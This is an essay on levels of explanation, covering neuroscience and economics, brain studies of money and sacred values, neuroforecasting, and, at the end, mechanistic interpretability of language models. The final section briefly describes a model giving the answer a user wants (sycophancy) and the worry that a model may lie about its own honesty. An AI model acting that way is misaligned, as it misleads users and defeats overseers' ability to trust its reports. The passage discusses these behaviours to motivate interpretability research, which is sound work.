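Carl Craver, who with Alexandrova defended a role for neuroscience in economics, thinks that levels in neuroscience are wholes and their working parts. His main example is a mouse that learns to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. The mouse's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, builds a map of the pool. It does so partly because the connections between certain neurons grow stronger, which happens partly because a type of receptor on those neurons becomes active. Each part is itself a mechanism with smaller parts. Researchers show that something is a working part by intervening on both the part and the whole. Damaging the hippocampus should make the mouse worse at finding the platform, and making the mouse search for the platform should change the activity in its hippocampus.

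Researchers can study the larger system something belongs to as well as its parts. A receptor contributes to a map of the pool only because of the network around it, and a brain region may do different things in different networks. The woman is likewise one part of a payment, along with the baker and either a banknote or, if she uses a card, two banks and their computers. The parts of a card payment include her neurons, but also a chip and a ledger.

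Molina Marchese (2026), in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*, argues that this arrangement is reductive, although it seems to suit pluralists because it doesn't explain everything at one level. To explain a mental phenomenon, mechanists locate it in the brain, break the mechanism into parts and show how the parts work together. He argues that this works only if they identify a type of phenomenon with a type of mechanism, and that doing so amounts to reduction. He mentions economic transactions as one of the kinds that many sciences regard as irreducible, although the mental states involved depend on individual brains.

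He may be right about mechanists who claim to have found what a certain kind of memory is. But a mechanist can study a recurring type of part, such as a receptor, without claiming that every memory of one kind has the same mechanism. And if every belief about money turned out to be a type of brain state, that would reduce part of psychology to neuroscience but not payments, because notes and banks are outside the brain.

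### Conditional irrelevance

Garfinkel's foxes and Jackson and Pettit's flask are both cases where the details stop mattering once we know something more general. Woodward makes this idea precise with his notion of conditional irrelevance. Take an effect, a few higher-level variables and a much larger set of lower-level variables. The lower-level variables are irrelevant to the effect, conditional on the higher-level ones, when three things are true:

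- Intervening on the higher-level variables can change the effect.
- Intervening on the lower-level variables can change the effect.
- Once the higher-level variables are fixed, no further change in the lower-level variables that is compatible with their values changes the effect.

For example, a litre of oxygen contains about 2 × 10^22 molecules, but anyone who knows its temperature and volume can work out its pressure without tracking any of them. Woodward notes that a few very unusual arrangements of molecules would behave differently, so the molecular details are almost, but not completely, irrelevant.

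In the case of the five-euro note, the effect to explain could be whether the woman has settled her debt to the baker. The higher-level variable is whether she hands over five euros in a form he has to accept. This variable matters because she would still owe him the money if the issuer had cancelled the note. The note's atoms matter too, because if she had burned it she would have had nothing to hand over. But as long as she hands over five valid euros, a crease or a coffee stain makes no difference to the debt.

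Woodward stresses that whether a detail is irrelevant always depends on the effect being explained. A crease in a banknote, for example, may matter a great deal to whether a ticket machine accepts it.

He also points out that conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realization. Notes and coins can both make up five euros, but this shows only that some physical differences don't matter. If the woman offers five hundred one-cent coins, they are worth five euros, but under European Union law the baker doesn't have to accept more than fifty coins in one payment. The amount alone therefore doesn't make the material irrelevant, so the higher-level variable had to include what the baker has to accept.

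Woodward concludes that a higher-level explanation is no better than a lower-level one that somebody could actually produce, but also no worse, because it leaves out nothing that makes a difference to the effect. But in practice nobody can produce a lower-level explanation of something like the stock market, and he thinks it matters whether people can actually give an explanation. For example, the physicist Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, yet he said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, in which some materials lose all electrical resistance. The explanation may have been implicit in his theory, but others won a Nobel Prize for working it out.

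Woodward's *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023) gives an example of partial independence. The equations for flowing liquids need one number from the molecular level, the liquid's viscosity, and little else. Microeconomics is independent of neurobiology to the extent that economists can model people's choices without it. A lower-level explanation can also depend on higher-level facts. For example, genes alone can't explain how a tumour grows if the stiffness of the surrounding tissue also affects it. A neural account of the woman's payment has the same problem, as the cancelled note showed.

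### A buyer with a brain injury

Conditional irrelevance can fail when the buyer has a brain injury. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) studied 13 people with damage to the ventromedial (lower middle) part of the frontal lobe, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. The participants chose between pairs of artworks, chocolate brands and gambles, and faced some pairs 15 times. One participant with ventromedial damage chose the chocolate brand they generally liked best over the one they generally liked least only 10 times out of 15. Healthy people were also inconsistent, because Yu and colleagues had picked items of similar value, but generally less so.

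*The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* summarises earlier studies which found that people with damage in this part of the brain violate transitivity more often. For example, they might choose milk chocolate over dark, dark over white, and white over milk. This could mean that they had no coherent ranking, or that they had one but wavered. Yu and colleagues used a statistical test designed to distinguish these possibilities. In 39 tests, 3 for each person with ventromedial damage, they found no significant evidence of an incoherent ranking.

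Suppose two shoppers have the same average preference for dark chocolate over milk, but only one has this damage. The injured shopper is more likely to buy milk chocolate today, so the state of their brains makes a difference to what they will probably buy, even though their average preferences are the same.

If the psychologist recorded how much each shopper wavers as well as their average preference, the injury might again be irrelevant to predicting the next purchase. Yu and colleagues estimated wavering from people's choices and how quickly they made them, using a model in which evidence builds up unevenly until it reaches a threshold. Knowing about the injury would still help to explain why the shopper wavers, and it would give the psychologist a reason to expect wavering before she had seen any choices.

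The evidence is limited. The difference in wavering between the injured and healthy groups only just reached statistical significance, and people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe also made more circular choices than healthy people. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of such injuries, describes the effects on consistency as small and notes that patients still make decisions readily. But Woodward expects failures of this kind to be common. He thinks neurobiology probably makes a difference to many psychological phenomena even when we know the psychological facts. In those cases, he thinks an explanation combining the two levels is better than a purely psychological one.

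### A worm with 302 neurons

Eronen and Bringmann, in *On worms, mirror neurons and explaining human behavior*, are much less hopeful about neuroscience. They consider what should be an easy case, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Scientists have mapped its whole genome and all the connections between its neurons, and they can activate chosen neurons with light. Yet they still cannot reliably predict the worm's behaviour from its nervous system. They predict it better with models based on data about its past behaviour, such as video recordings of its movement.

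The same connections between neurons can do different jobs, because neurons release molecules that change how other neurons respond, a process known as neuromodulation. In the worm C. elegans, for example, activity in a neuron called AIA can accompany either moving forward or staying in one area, depending on whether the worm smells food, so nobody could learn what AIA does from the wiring diagram alone.

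A human brain has about 85 billion neurons, roughly 280 million times as many as the worm. The smallest unit that a typical brain scan measures contains at least 100,000 neurons, more than 300 times the worm's total. Eronen and Bringmann accept that neuroscientists might overcome this problem by finding a few variables that make the detail irrelevant, as temperature does for a gas. But the molecules in a gas are alike, while each neuron has its own history and connections, so such variables may not exist.

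People nevertheless predict each other well. Pedestrians waiting at a traffic light cross the road when it turns green, but they would not start walking if the same light turned green in a lecture hall. Eronen and Bringmann argue that this is because people learn shared rules and correct those who break them, which makes behaviour far more orderly than the brains that produce it. The baker can rely on a stranger to pay because both learned how shops work. Eronen and Bringmann add that "norms are not visible in brain states".

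The worm example is stronger evidence against some kinds of neuroscience than others. The molecules that change AIA's role are part of the worm's neurobiology, so the example shows that a wiring diagram is not enough, but a fuller neural theory might do better. The argument also applies mainly to theories built up neuron by neuron. An injury like EVR's can help a doctor predict trouble even if nobody knows what any single neuron does. No scan could show that a customer ought to pay, but her brain must differ in some way from the brain of someone who never learned that rule.

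### Whether anything goes

Pluralists who say that the right explanation depends on the question don't have to accept every explanation that somebody finds satisfying, though critics may suspect that they do. Once the questioner has chosen the contrast, the facts determine the answer. If the card machine was working, a broken machine doesn't explain why the woman paid in cash, even if the baker finds that explanation satisfying.

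Pluralists can also reject an explanation that is true but doesn't address the contrast in the question. Hunt's appeal to brain changes fails in this way if the question is why novels, rather than other reading, spread the idea of human rights.

Not every description counts as a level. Robertson and Wilson point out that dropping a few decimal places from a measurement produces a coarser description but explains nothing new. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, use a stricter standard. They count one generalisation as more explanatory than another if we can use it to answer a wider range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They acknowledge that explanations can be good in other ways, and that measuring those might produce a different ranking.

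Pluralism is less helpful in deciding which questions deserve an answer, which matters when research money is limited. Eronen and Bringmann write that the American National Institute of Mental Health, the world's largest funder of mental health research, has in recent decades strongly favoured neuroscience and genetics over traditional psychology. A pluralist can agree that both kinds of research explain something and still have no view about how to divide the budget.

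### Where the positions part

One remaining disagreement is whether neural detail changes the answer once we know the social and psychological facts. Gul and Pesendorfer think economists never need it, whereas Woodward expects psychologists often will. The examples suggest that neural detail doesn't change the answer to whether the woman has settled her debt. Whether it changes the answer to what an injured shopper buys depends on how much a psychologist has already measured.

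The positions also differ on whether neural data improve prediction. Craver and Alexandrova hope that knowing the mechanism behind a choice will let economists tell when their models are about to fail. Eronen and Bringmann expect more from studying behaviour and its context. Researchers could test this by giving two forecasters the same records of people's past choices, giving only one of them those people's brain scans as well, and seeing who predicts their next choices better.

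Finally, they disagree about whether any level is privileged. *The levels problem in psychopathology* (Eronen, 2021) distinguishes Bickle's way of privileging the brain from a milder view that psychological explanations are real but weaker, so researchers should focus on neurobiology. Eronen and Bringmann reject both, but they privilege a level themselves when they conclude that psychology and the study of behaviour have the best prospects for explaining human behaviour. A consistent pluralist would resist that as a general rule too, since psychologists could have studied EVR's behaviour for years without finding out that surgery had caused the change.

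## What brain data add to explanations of money and rights

EVR's doctors learned something from his brain scan that they could not have learned from his bank statements. Studies of how healthy people respond to money and moral rules should also add something that an economist, a lawyer or a well-made questionnaire could not supply.

Researchers can use brain data to decode thoughts, predict behavior or explain it, and explaining is the hardest. A computer program decodes a scan when it works out that a woman is thinking about contracts rather than gravity. The scan is useful for prediction if it also helps someone forecast that she will sign a contract tomorrow. But researchers could do both without knowing why she signs, just as a sailor can use a barometer to predict a storm without knowing what causes storms. Explaining her decision means finding something that made a difference to it.

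### Coins that stopped being money

When the euro replaced the French franc in 2002, franc coins looked the same but could no longer buy anything. Tallon-Baudry, Meyniel and Bourgeois-Gironde (2011), in *Fast and Automatic Activation of an Abstract Representation of Money*, used this change to test whether the brain responds to a coin's status as well as its appearance.

Researchers showed photographs of coins to 16 French adults who were old enough to have managed a budget in francs. The coins were euros and francs, which the participants knew well, and Australian dollars and Finnish marks, which none of them had ever used. Only the euros and dollars were still in use at the time. The researchers used two coins from each currency and made all the photographs black and white, equally bright and the same size.

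Before the recording, participants watched a slideshow that gave each coin's value, its country and whether it was still in use, then took a multiple-choice quiz on these facts. They repeated the slideshow and quiz until they made no mistakes, which took a few minutes. During the recording, they only had to press a button whenever the same picture appeared twice in a row, so they didn't need to think about whether a coin was money. The pictures included scrambled versions of the coins, made by cutting each picture into eight pie-shaped slices and rearranging them.

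The researchers used magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Between 150 and 175 milliseconds after a coin appeared, the response to coins in use was weaker than the response to withdrawn ones. It seemed to come from a low area at the back of the right hemisphere that helps people recognise objects. The difference was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar coins, and the researchers found none for the scrambled pictures. The coin's value, ten cents or a whole unit, affected the response only later, between 175 and 200 milliseconds.

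Tallon-Baudry and colleagues suggest that the brain has a general category of money that doesn't depend on having used a particular coin. They were surprised by the speed of the brain's response, because people usually need at least 300 milliseconds to distinguish a real word from an invented one such as "sapon", and words, like coins, have meaning only by social agreement.

If the result is right, it adds to the social description of money. A historian can say which coins were money in 2011, but not whether people notice a coin's status as money before its value, or whether they notice it when they have no reason to care. These are facts about how people represent money, so they bear on the concept of money rather than the institution.

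However, participants had just learned which coins were still in use, so the response to the dollars and marks may reflect a fact they had memorised minutes earlier. The researchers accept that the effect depends on knowledge, but this knowledge was about which coins were current and which obsolete. The brain might distinguish current from obsolete postage stamps in the same way, in which case the response would track a category broader than money.

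The experiment also included only four coins that were in use and four that were not, and the two groups may have differed in design. The scrambled pictures help rule out differences in brightness or fine texture. But slicing up a coin also breaks up any portrait or large numeral on it, so the scrambled pictures can't rule out an effect of the whole design. A better test would use two invented coins, with half the participants told that only the first was in use and half told that only the second was. If the brain response followed what people had been told, the design could not be responsible. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues say that confirming their interpretation would take experiments in various countries with different coins.

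A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the window between 150 and 175 milliseconds using the same recordings they then used to test it. They searched the data from all 151 sensors for a time when a coin's status seemed to matter, then tested the effect at that time. Even if status had no effect, random variation would make the responses differ at some moment. For illustration, suppose the 300 milliseconds after a coin appears are divided into twelve windows of 25 milliseconds, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%, even for a single sensor. If researchers test only the most promising window, the result will look more convincing than it should.

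The researchers chose the brain area more carefully than the time window. They used the area where the average response across all the pictures was strongest, which did not favour either group of coins. But the comparisons for familiar and unfamiliar coins both used the time window they had found by searching. Choosing a window where the overall difference is large makes both comparisons likely to show a difference, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Repeating the experiment with new participants and a window fixed in advance would avoid this problem.

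Even if the result were replicated, it would not explain the institution of money. The researchers had to know what European governments had done in 2002 to sort the coins into groups, and they could not have learned this from the brain recordings.

Tallon-Baudry and colleagues also suggest that money probably succeeded around the world partly because the brain handles coins easily. Adults who grew up with coins are poor evidence for this historical claim, since their brains may handle coins easily as a result of living with money. The researchers do mention that monkeys can learn to use coins, which fits Bourgeois-Gironde's idea that money relies on older abilities.

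### Buying power and face value

Brain data might be more useful where two psychological explanations predict the same behaviour. Money illusion may be an example. A worker who prefers the bigger number on her payslip may never have worked out what her wages will buy, or she may have registered their real value and then let the larger number sway her. Her choice alone would not show which explanation is correct.

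Yu and Huang (2013), in *A Nickel Ain't Worth a Dime Anymore*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 19 people as they gambled. Participants could spend their winnings only on goods from one of two catalogues, which offered the same 40 items at different prices. At the start of each round, they learned whether the cheap or the expensive catalogue applied. They then chose between two landscape photographs and found out how much they had won or lost.

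Afterwards, participants rated on a ten-point scale how pleasant various outcomes had felt. On average, they gave 8.2 to winning ¥20 with the expensive catalogue and 5.8 to winning ¥10 with the cheap one, though the two sums were supposed to buy the same goods. Fifteen of the 19 showed some money illusion in their ratings.

In the brain recordings, however, the response to a gamble's outcome depended on what the money would buy. About 250 milliseconds after people learn the outcome, a signal at the front of the scalp tends to be more negative for losses than for wins. This difference was 1.5 microvolts when goods were cheap and 0.2 when they were expensive. The signal did not differ significantly between the ¥10 and ¥20 outcomes that had the same buying power. Yu and Huang conclude that the brain registers the real value of money quickly but may then ignore it.

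This would add to the economist's account by suggesting that people with money illusion don't simply lack information about prices, but the evidence for it is weak. The claim that the signal doesn't depend on face value rests on finding no significant difference, and a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate one. A signal of real value should also respond more strongly to ¥20 than to ¥10 when the catalogue is the same, since ¥20 then buys twice as much, but the gap between losses and wins did not change significantly with the amount. The signal may have been responding to the words "cheap" and "expensive" more than to anything participants had worked out about their money.

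The paper also probably misstates the prices, describing goods in the expensive catalogue as costing 50% more. If they did, ¥20 spent from that catalogue would buy as much as ¥13.33 spent from the cheap one, and people would be right to prefer it to ¥10. Prices in the cheap catalogue ran from ¥1.40 to ¥24.60, and participants' winnings from ¥2.80 to ¥49.20, exactly twice as much, which suggests that the expensive catalogue was also twice the price. But the claim that participants suffered from money illusion depends on the expensive catalogue having been twice the price.

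Yu and Huang also describe an earlier brain-scanning study in which Weber, Rangel and colleagues found that activity in a region at the front of the brain rose with the face value of prizes even when their buying power stayed the same. Both results could be correct, since different parts of the brain may respond to different things. In that case, neither result would show how the brain as a whole values money, and researchers would still have to study people's choices to see which response influenced those choices.

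### Identifying abstract words from scans

People can also think about money and rights without seeing a coin or a courtroom. *Measuring Abstract Concepts using fMRI and the Implicit Semantic Accessibility Procedure* (Vargas, 2022) describes an experiment by Vargas and Marcel Just in which a program identified abstract words from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans, which track changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The 28 words included "contract", "crime" and "ethics", as well as "gravity", "gossip" and "faith", but not "money" or "human rights".

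The results come from nine people, because a tenth fell asleep in the scanner. Before the scan, each person wrote down three properties of every word. For "contract", someone might have written "promise", "signature" and "lawyer". In the scanner, they saw each word six times, for three seconds each time, and thought about its properties. The program learned from four of the six rounds which pattern of activity went with which word. It then took the average pattern for a word from the other two rounds and ranked all 28 words by how likely each was to be the one the person had seen.

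The program's score, called rank accuracy, is 1 if the correct word comes first in its list and 0 if it comes last, so guessing would average 0.5. The program scored 0.82, which means the correct word came about sixth out of 28 on average. When trained on data from eight people and tested on the ninth, it scored 0.74, or about eighth on average.

The second result bears on Fodor's argument that people might achieve the same psychological end by many different neural means. If each person's brain handled the idea of a contract completely differently, scans of eight people would not help interpret a ninth person's scan. The evidence is coarse, however, because similar patterns in a scan could hide large differences between individual cells.

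Successful decoding doesn't by itself show what makes a contract different from a crime, because the program could use any reliable difference between the patterns, including differences caused by how the words look on a screen. Vargas reports that a factor corresponding to word length accounted for 8.4% of the variation in the patterns, compared with 6.9% for a factor corresponding to social content. But leaving out brain areas involved in seeing and hearing words lowered the program's score only from 0.82 to 0.80, so the appearance of the words can't account for most of its success.

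Two other factors seemed to reflect whether people represent a concept mainly in words and whether it concerns the outside world or themselves. To check these interpretations, the researchers asked other people to rate the words on each dimension, then used the ratings to predict the brain pattern for a word the model had not been trained on. The rank accuracy was well above chance, at 0.78 according to Vargas and 0.71 according to *Examination of the Neural and Semantic Structure of Abstract Concepts*, a separate abstract describing the same experiment.

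The most interesting result for human rights is that "equality", which the researchers had classed as a mathematical term, scored close to "pride" and "gossip" on the social dimension. Participants may therefore have been thinking of equality between people rather than between numbers. The researchers could presumably also have discovered this by reading the properties that participants wrote down.

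In a later study, Vargas and Just found the same dimensions in speakers of Mandarin and English, plus another dimension related to how far a concept relies on rules. The finding makes it more plausible that people in different societies understand abstract concepts in broadly similar ways. But the more similar their brain patterns are, the less those patterns can explain why Chinese and American contract law differ.

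Questionnaires have so far studied the concept of a right more directly than brain data have. Psychologists in Bologna asked 567 people, about half of them with legal training, to rate words including "rights", "duty", "contract" and "property". The ratings covered such things as how easily they could think of a context for a word, how pleasant it was, and how far they experienced what it stood for through touch. People with legal training rated the institutional words higher on all of these than people from other fields did. Perhaps property seems more tangible to people who regularly handle deeds.

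These ratings, collected without brain scans, suggest that a person's concept of a right depends partly on her education. Each comparison rests on only about 15 to 23 raters per group, though, because each person rated the words in only one respect. Brain scans could help show whether lawyers draw on memories of touch whenever they understand the word "property", or only when somebody asks them about touch.

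### Values that people refuse to sell

Brain data might also help to explain actions that involve rights, such as a guard's refusal to torture a prisoner. The guard might have weighed the likely consequences and decided against torture, or he might have followed a rule that forbids it whatever the consequences. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) tried to find out which kind of thinking underlies values that people refuse to trade for money.

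Researchers scanned 32 people while they read statements ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". Participants then chose between 62 pairs of opposite statements. After the scan, they learned that they could sell their choices. For each one, they could name a price between $1 and $100 or refuse to sell. Those who named a price rolled two ten-sided dice to produce an offer. If the offer was higher than their price, they received the offered amount and later signed a document endorsing the opposite statement. For example, someone who asked $30 for her belief in God and rolled 70 would receive $70 and sign a statement that she did not believe.

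The auction discourages bluffing, because asking for more than her true price could lose the woman a good sale without raising the offer. If she would accept $30 but asked for $60, she would miss out on an offer of $45.

The researchers treated the values that people refused to sell as sacred. Participants had first read statements about the values before they knew about the auction. Two areas on the left side of the brain were more active when they read about values they later refused to sell than when they read about values they later sold. One was the temporoparietal junction, which the same participants had tended to use when making choices they later described as a matter of right and wrong. The other was part of the prefrontal cortex that earlier studies had linked to retrieving rules. Some areas linked to weighing costs and benefits were more active for the values people were willing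 to sell. Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules rather than by calculating costs and benefits.

The difference in the prefrontal area remained significant when the researchers excluded statements about anything that American or international law forbids, leaving others such as those about belief in God. They excluded these statements because many of the values are also laws, so participants might just have been remembering what is illegal.

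The data still don't fully support their conclusion. A brain area usually contributes to more than one mental activity, so seeing it active doesn't reveal which one is happening. The prefrontal area also helps with language, and other studies have linked the temporoparietal junction to thinking about other people's beliefs. The researchers had better evidence about the junction because they used participants' accounts of their choices to identify it, but they had turned to brain scans partly because such accounts can be unreliable. Participants gave "right and wrong" as the reason for 73% of their choices about sacred values, compared with 28% of their other choices, so a questionnaire had already suggested much the same conclusion.

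Participants may also have given up little by refusing to sell. They received the average of what they had earned across all 62 items, so even a sale at $100 would have added only about $1.60 to their pay. Someone might refuse that without regarding the value as sacred. Two findings favour the researchers' classification. The values that people most often refused to sell concerned the protection of human life, especially children's lives. And when participants made the same choices again 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer for 96% of the values they had refused to sell.

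If other experiments supported the conclusion, it would help explain why offering a person more money sometimes fails to change his mind, which a negotiator might need to know. But it would not show that anyone has a right. One guard could treat a prisoner's safety as sacred, and another could feel just as strongly that heretics deserve punishment. The experiment sorts values by whether people will give them up for money, so both convictions could produce the same pattern of brain activity.

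### Forecasting what a crowd will do

One way to test whether brain data add anything is to compare forecasts that use them with forecasts that use only behavioural data. Brian Knutson and his colleagues at Stanford have run several experiments that come close to this. They focus on the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that becomes active when people anticipate something good.

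Brain activity could forecast a crowd's choices better than the choices of the people in the scanner do. The proposed explanation is that a choice combines an appeal that most people feel with tastes peculiar to each person. Suppose that a film about whales has a general appeal of 3 and a film about chess has a general appeal of 1. A researcher scans a group of chess players, for whom the chess film is worth an extra 4. They value it at 5 and the whale film at 3, so they choose the chess film, while the wider public prefers the whale film. If the accumbens responded mainly to general appeal, the researcher could forecast the public's choice from the chess players' brain activity, even though their choices would mislead her.

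*When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) tested whether brain activity could predict which of 36 documentary films would reach their funding targets on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Thirty people in a scanner decided whether to contribute some of their own payment to each film, weeks before the funding outcomes were known. A model using their brain activity correctly classified 59.1% of the outcomes, compared with 52.9% for a model using their choices and ratings. In a second study with new films and participants, the figures were 61.1% and 55.8%.

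In the same research, a participant's own ratings were the best predictor of whether that person would contribute. Predictions based on those ratings were correct 86.4% of the time, compared with only 57.8% for predictions based on activity in the chosen brain areas.

The advantage in forecasting the crowd was small, and the researchers may have exaggerated it by choosing which moments of brain activity to use partly according to whether they distinguished the successful films. The type of picture in the appeal was a much simpler clue. In the first study, 10 of the 12 films whose appeals showed a face reached their targets, compared with 6 of the 12 that showed text and 2 of the 12 that showed a place. Predicting success for every face, failure for every place and the same outcome for every text appeal would have been right for 26 of the 36 films, or 72%. That calculation has the benefit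 of hindsight, and the accumbens result survived when the researchers took the type of picture into account, but it suggests that forecasters should examine the advertisements themselves before paying for brain scans.

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, reused brain data from earlier studies of crowdfunding and online videos. They recruited new groups of people online, 2,956 for the crowdfunding films and 992 for the videos, and measured how popular each item was. They then tested whether the laboratory participants' choices or activity in two brain areas, the accumbens and part of the prefrontal cortex, accounted for more of the variation in popularity.

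| What the online group judged | Variation accounted for by laboratory choices | By brain activity | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 crowdfunding projects | 9.9% | 25.2% | 31.1% |
| 32 videos | 0.5% | 21.6% | 22.7% |

The brain model had a slight advantage because it used two measurements and the behavioural model only one, and adding a measurement can never make a model of this kind fit worse. The brain model still fits better after the standard correction for this, which reduces the figures for crowdfunding to about 7% for choices and 21% for brain activity, and the figures for videos to roughly zero and 16%.

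The paper's text gives the wrong test statistic for the accumbens in the video study. It reports 4.09, but dividing the coefficient by the standard error in the table gives about 2.8, which is also the highest value compatible with accounting for 21.6% of the variation across 32 videos. The result is still statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

The researchers also tested their explanation by grouping the online participants by how closely they resembled the laboratory participants in age, education and other respects. For crowdfunding, laboratory choices helped predict the behaviour of the most similar quarter of the online group but not the least similar quarter, while accumbens activity helped predict both about equally well. This fits the idea that the accumbens responds to a more widely shared appeal. The video results fit less well, because laboratory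 choices did not significantly predict the behaviour of even the most similar online participants.

The study provides limited evidence about forecasting for two reasons. The researchers fitted their models to the same films and videos whose popularity they were trying to explain, so these percentages don't show how well the models would do with new ones. And the online groups were paid volunteers, whose preferences correlated only weakly with what had happened on the real websites (0.12 for crowdfunding and 0.24 for videos). A company that wanted to know what such volunteers liked could ask a few hundred more of them.

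Real markets can be harder to forecast. Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021), in *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, scanned people as they looked at charts of real share prices and decided whether to bet that the price would rise the next day. In the first experiment, accumbens activity was higher before a rise, but this result did not hold up in a second experiment, whose plan the researchers had published in advance. In both experiments, a region called the anterior insula was more active before a price changed direction. But in the second experiment, a model that combined brain activity, choices and past prices did not do significantly better than simpler models.

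When the researchers trained a program on one experiment and tested it on the other, it predicted the direction of prices correctly 59% of the time, and 64% when they swapped the experiments. That accuracy would be valuable to an investor if it lasted. But the prices were from 2015 and the experiments took place in 2016, so nobody has yet used this method to show that scanning people helps forecast future prices.

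The timing also makes it clear that predicting an outcome doesn't explain it. The participants' brains could not have moved share prices that had already changed. Likewise, activity in 30 people at Stanford did not make strangers on Kickstarter pay for a film. At most, the films caused similar responses in both groups, and the strangers' own responses helped cause their contributions. To explain the funding, researchers would have to show that changing the response also changes what people fund. They could start by showing half of an audience a more exciting funding appeal for the same film.

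Such an experiment might well support a psychological explanation, such as the idea that people fund projects that quickly excite them. The brain data would still have added something, because participants' own reports of excitement in the 2017 research did not forecast which films would succeed. Even Gul and Pesendorfer, who deny that facts about the brain can refute an economic model, could welcome a measurement that helped forecast choices.

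The forecasting studies concern films, videos and shares, not money itself, and everyone involved already accepts dollars. Forecasting whether people will accept a new currency could be quite different, because a shopkeeper's decision depends less on whether the new notes excite her than on whether she expects her suppliers to take them. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal area, whose responses varied more from person to person in their experiments, might be a better guide where social considerations matter more. A useful study would scan shopkeepers as they considered the new notes, then check whether the scans predicted acceptance better than asking the shopkeepers what they thought other people would do.

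## Which level to study in an artificial neural network

A language model is an artificial neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The people who wrote the text had money and human rights, so a model can learn to use both terms from their writing without ever taking part in a purchase or a court case.

The inside of a language model is an obvious place to look for the reason it gave a particular answer about money. But nothing there explains why a five-euro note buys bread, since the note would still buy bread if every language model disappeared.

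Suppose a man asks a language model whether a shop in Delhi has to accept his old 500 rupee notes. The model says yes, although India withdrew these notes in 2016. Its training text may have contained too little about the withdrawal, or it may have confused the old notes with the new 500 rupee notes that India issued afterwards. It may also have had the right information but given the man the answer he seemed to want, a tendency known as sycophancy. Developers would need a different remedy for each of these causes, even though the answer is the same.

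### Looking for mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what an artificial neural network does in terms of its internal representations and computations. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that this research is urgent because developers don't write the rules their models follow. They choose a design and a training method, and the rules emerge from training as billions of numbers.

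Most units in language models respond to a mix of unrelated concepts, not to one concept each as researchers once hoped. Researchers now look for features, which are patterns of activation, often across many units, that they take to stand for a concept. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

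Anthropic's researchers have also traced how features combine into "circuits". When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". Tracing the rupee answer in the same way might show whether any feature related to the withdrawal became active before the model answered yes.

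Amodei's best argument for looking inside a model is that it may lie when asked whether it is honest. He compares asking it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The reply may tell you something, but you would be unwise to rely on it. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the steps of an explanation to match what happens at each stage inside the network. Suppose a model gives the correct total, sixty euros, for twelve loaves at five euros each. It might have multiplied, added five twelve times or reproduced the answer from its training text. An explanation that cites the wrong method could still predict the right answer, but it would not meet this requirement.

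Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there are such steps to find, because a network can handle new cases only if training has given it some internal structure that reflects regularities in the world. But people might not be able to understand that structure. They call a concept "alien" if a network relies on it and no human could ever grasp it. The weak form of their principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand most of what matters to a network's behaviour, and the strong form is that people can understand all of it. They offer this as a conjecture and don't argue for it, and they say that a good argument against even the weak form should make researchers reconsider the whole project.

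Social concepts look like a favourable case for this optimism, since models learn them from people who already have them. But a model might answer questions about money by using some regularity in its training text that nobody has noticed or named.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of understanding networks completely. It compares testing a model from outside to fixing a program by printing out a few values. A debugger, which shows the program's inner state as it runs, often reveals that the programmer's assumptions were wrong. The essay also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

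The essay reports progress towards simpler explanations. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, or more than 1,500 channels in total. A newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, researchers got these simpler circuits by training new networks designed to be easy to interpret. The author also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the field's strictest tests.

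### Starting from larger patterns

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think researchers should start with a language model's large-scale patterns rather than its smallest parts. They expect this to teach researchers more because language models are complex systems with vast numbers of weak connections. Meteorologists, similarly, don't forecast rain by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain what someone does by adding up the contribution of every neuron.

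They also doubt that a good explanation could be short enough to understand. The numbers in an advanced model take up terabytes and a paragraph less than a kilobyte, so a paragraph that captured the model's behaviour would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. They suggest that if this were possible, developers could probably have built a much simpler model.

A short explanation is also likely to omit exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. For example, researchers might conclude that a model treats a banknote as valid if the country that issued it still exists. That rule could fit nearly every note they tried but fail for the old rupees.

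Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with work at DeepMind, where researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in a model called Chinchilla. These components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) adds that Anthropic's researchers got interpretable circuit diagrams for only about 35% of the prompts they tried.

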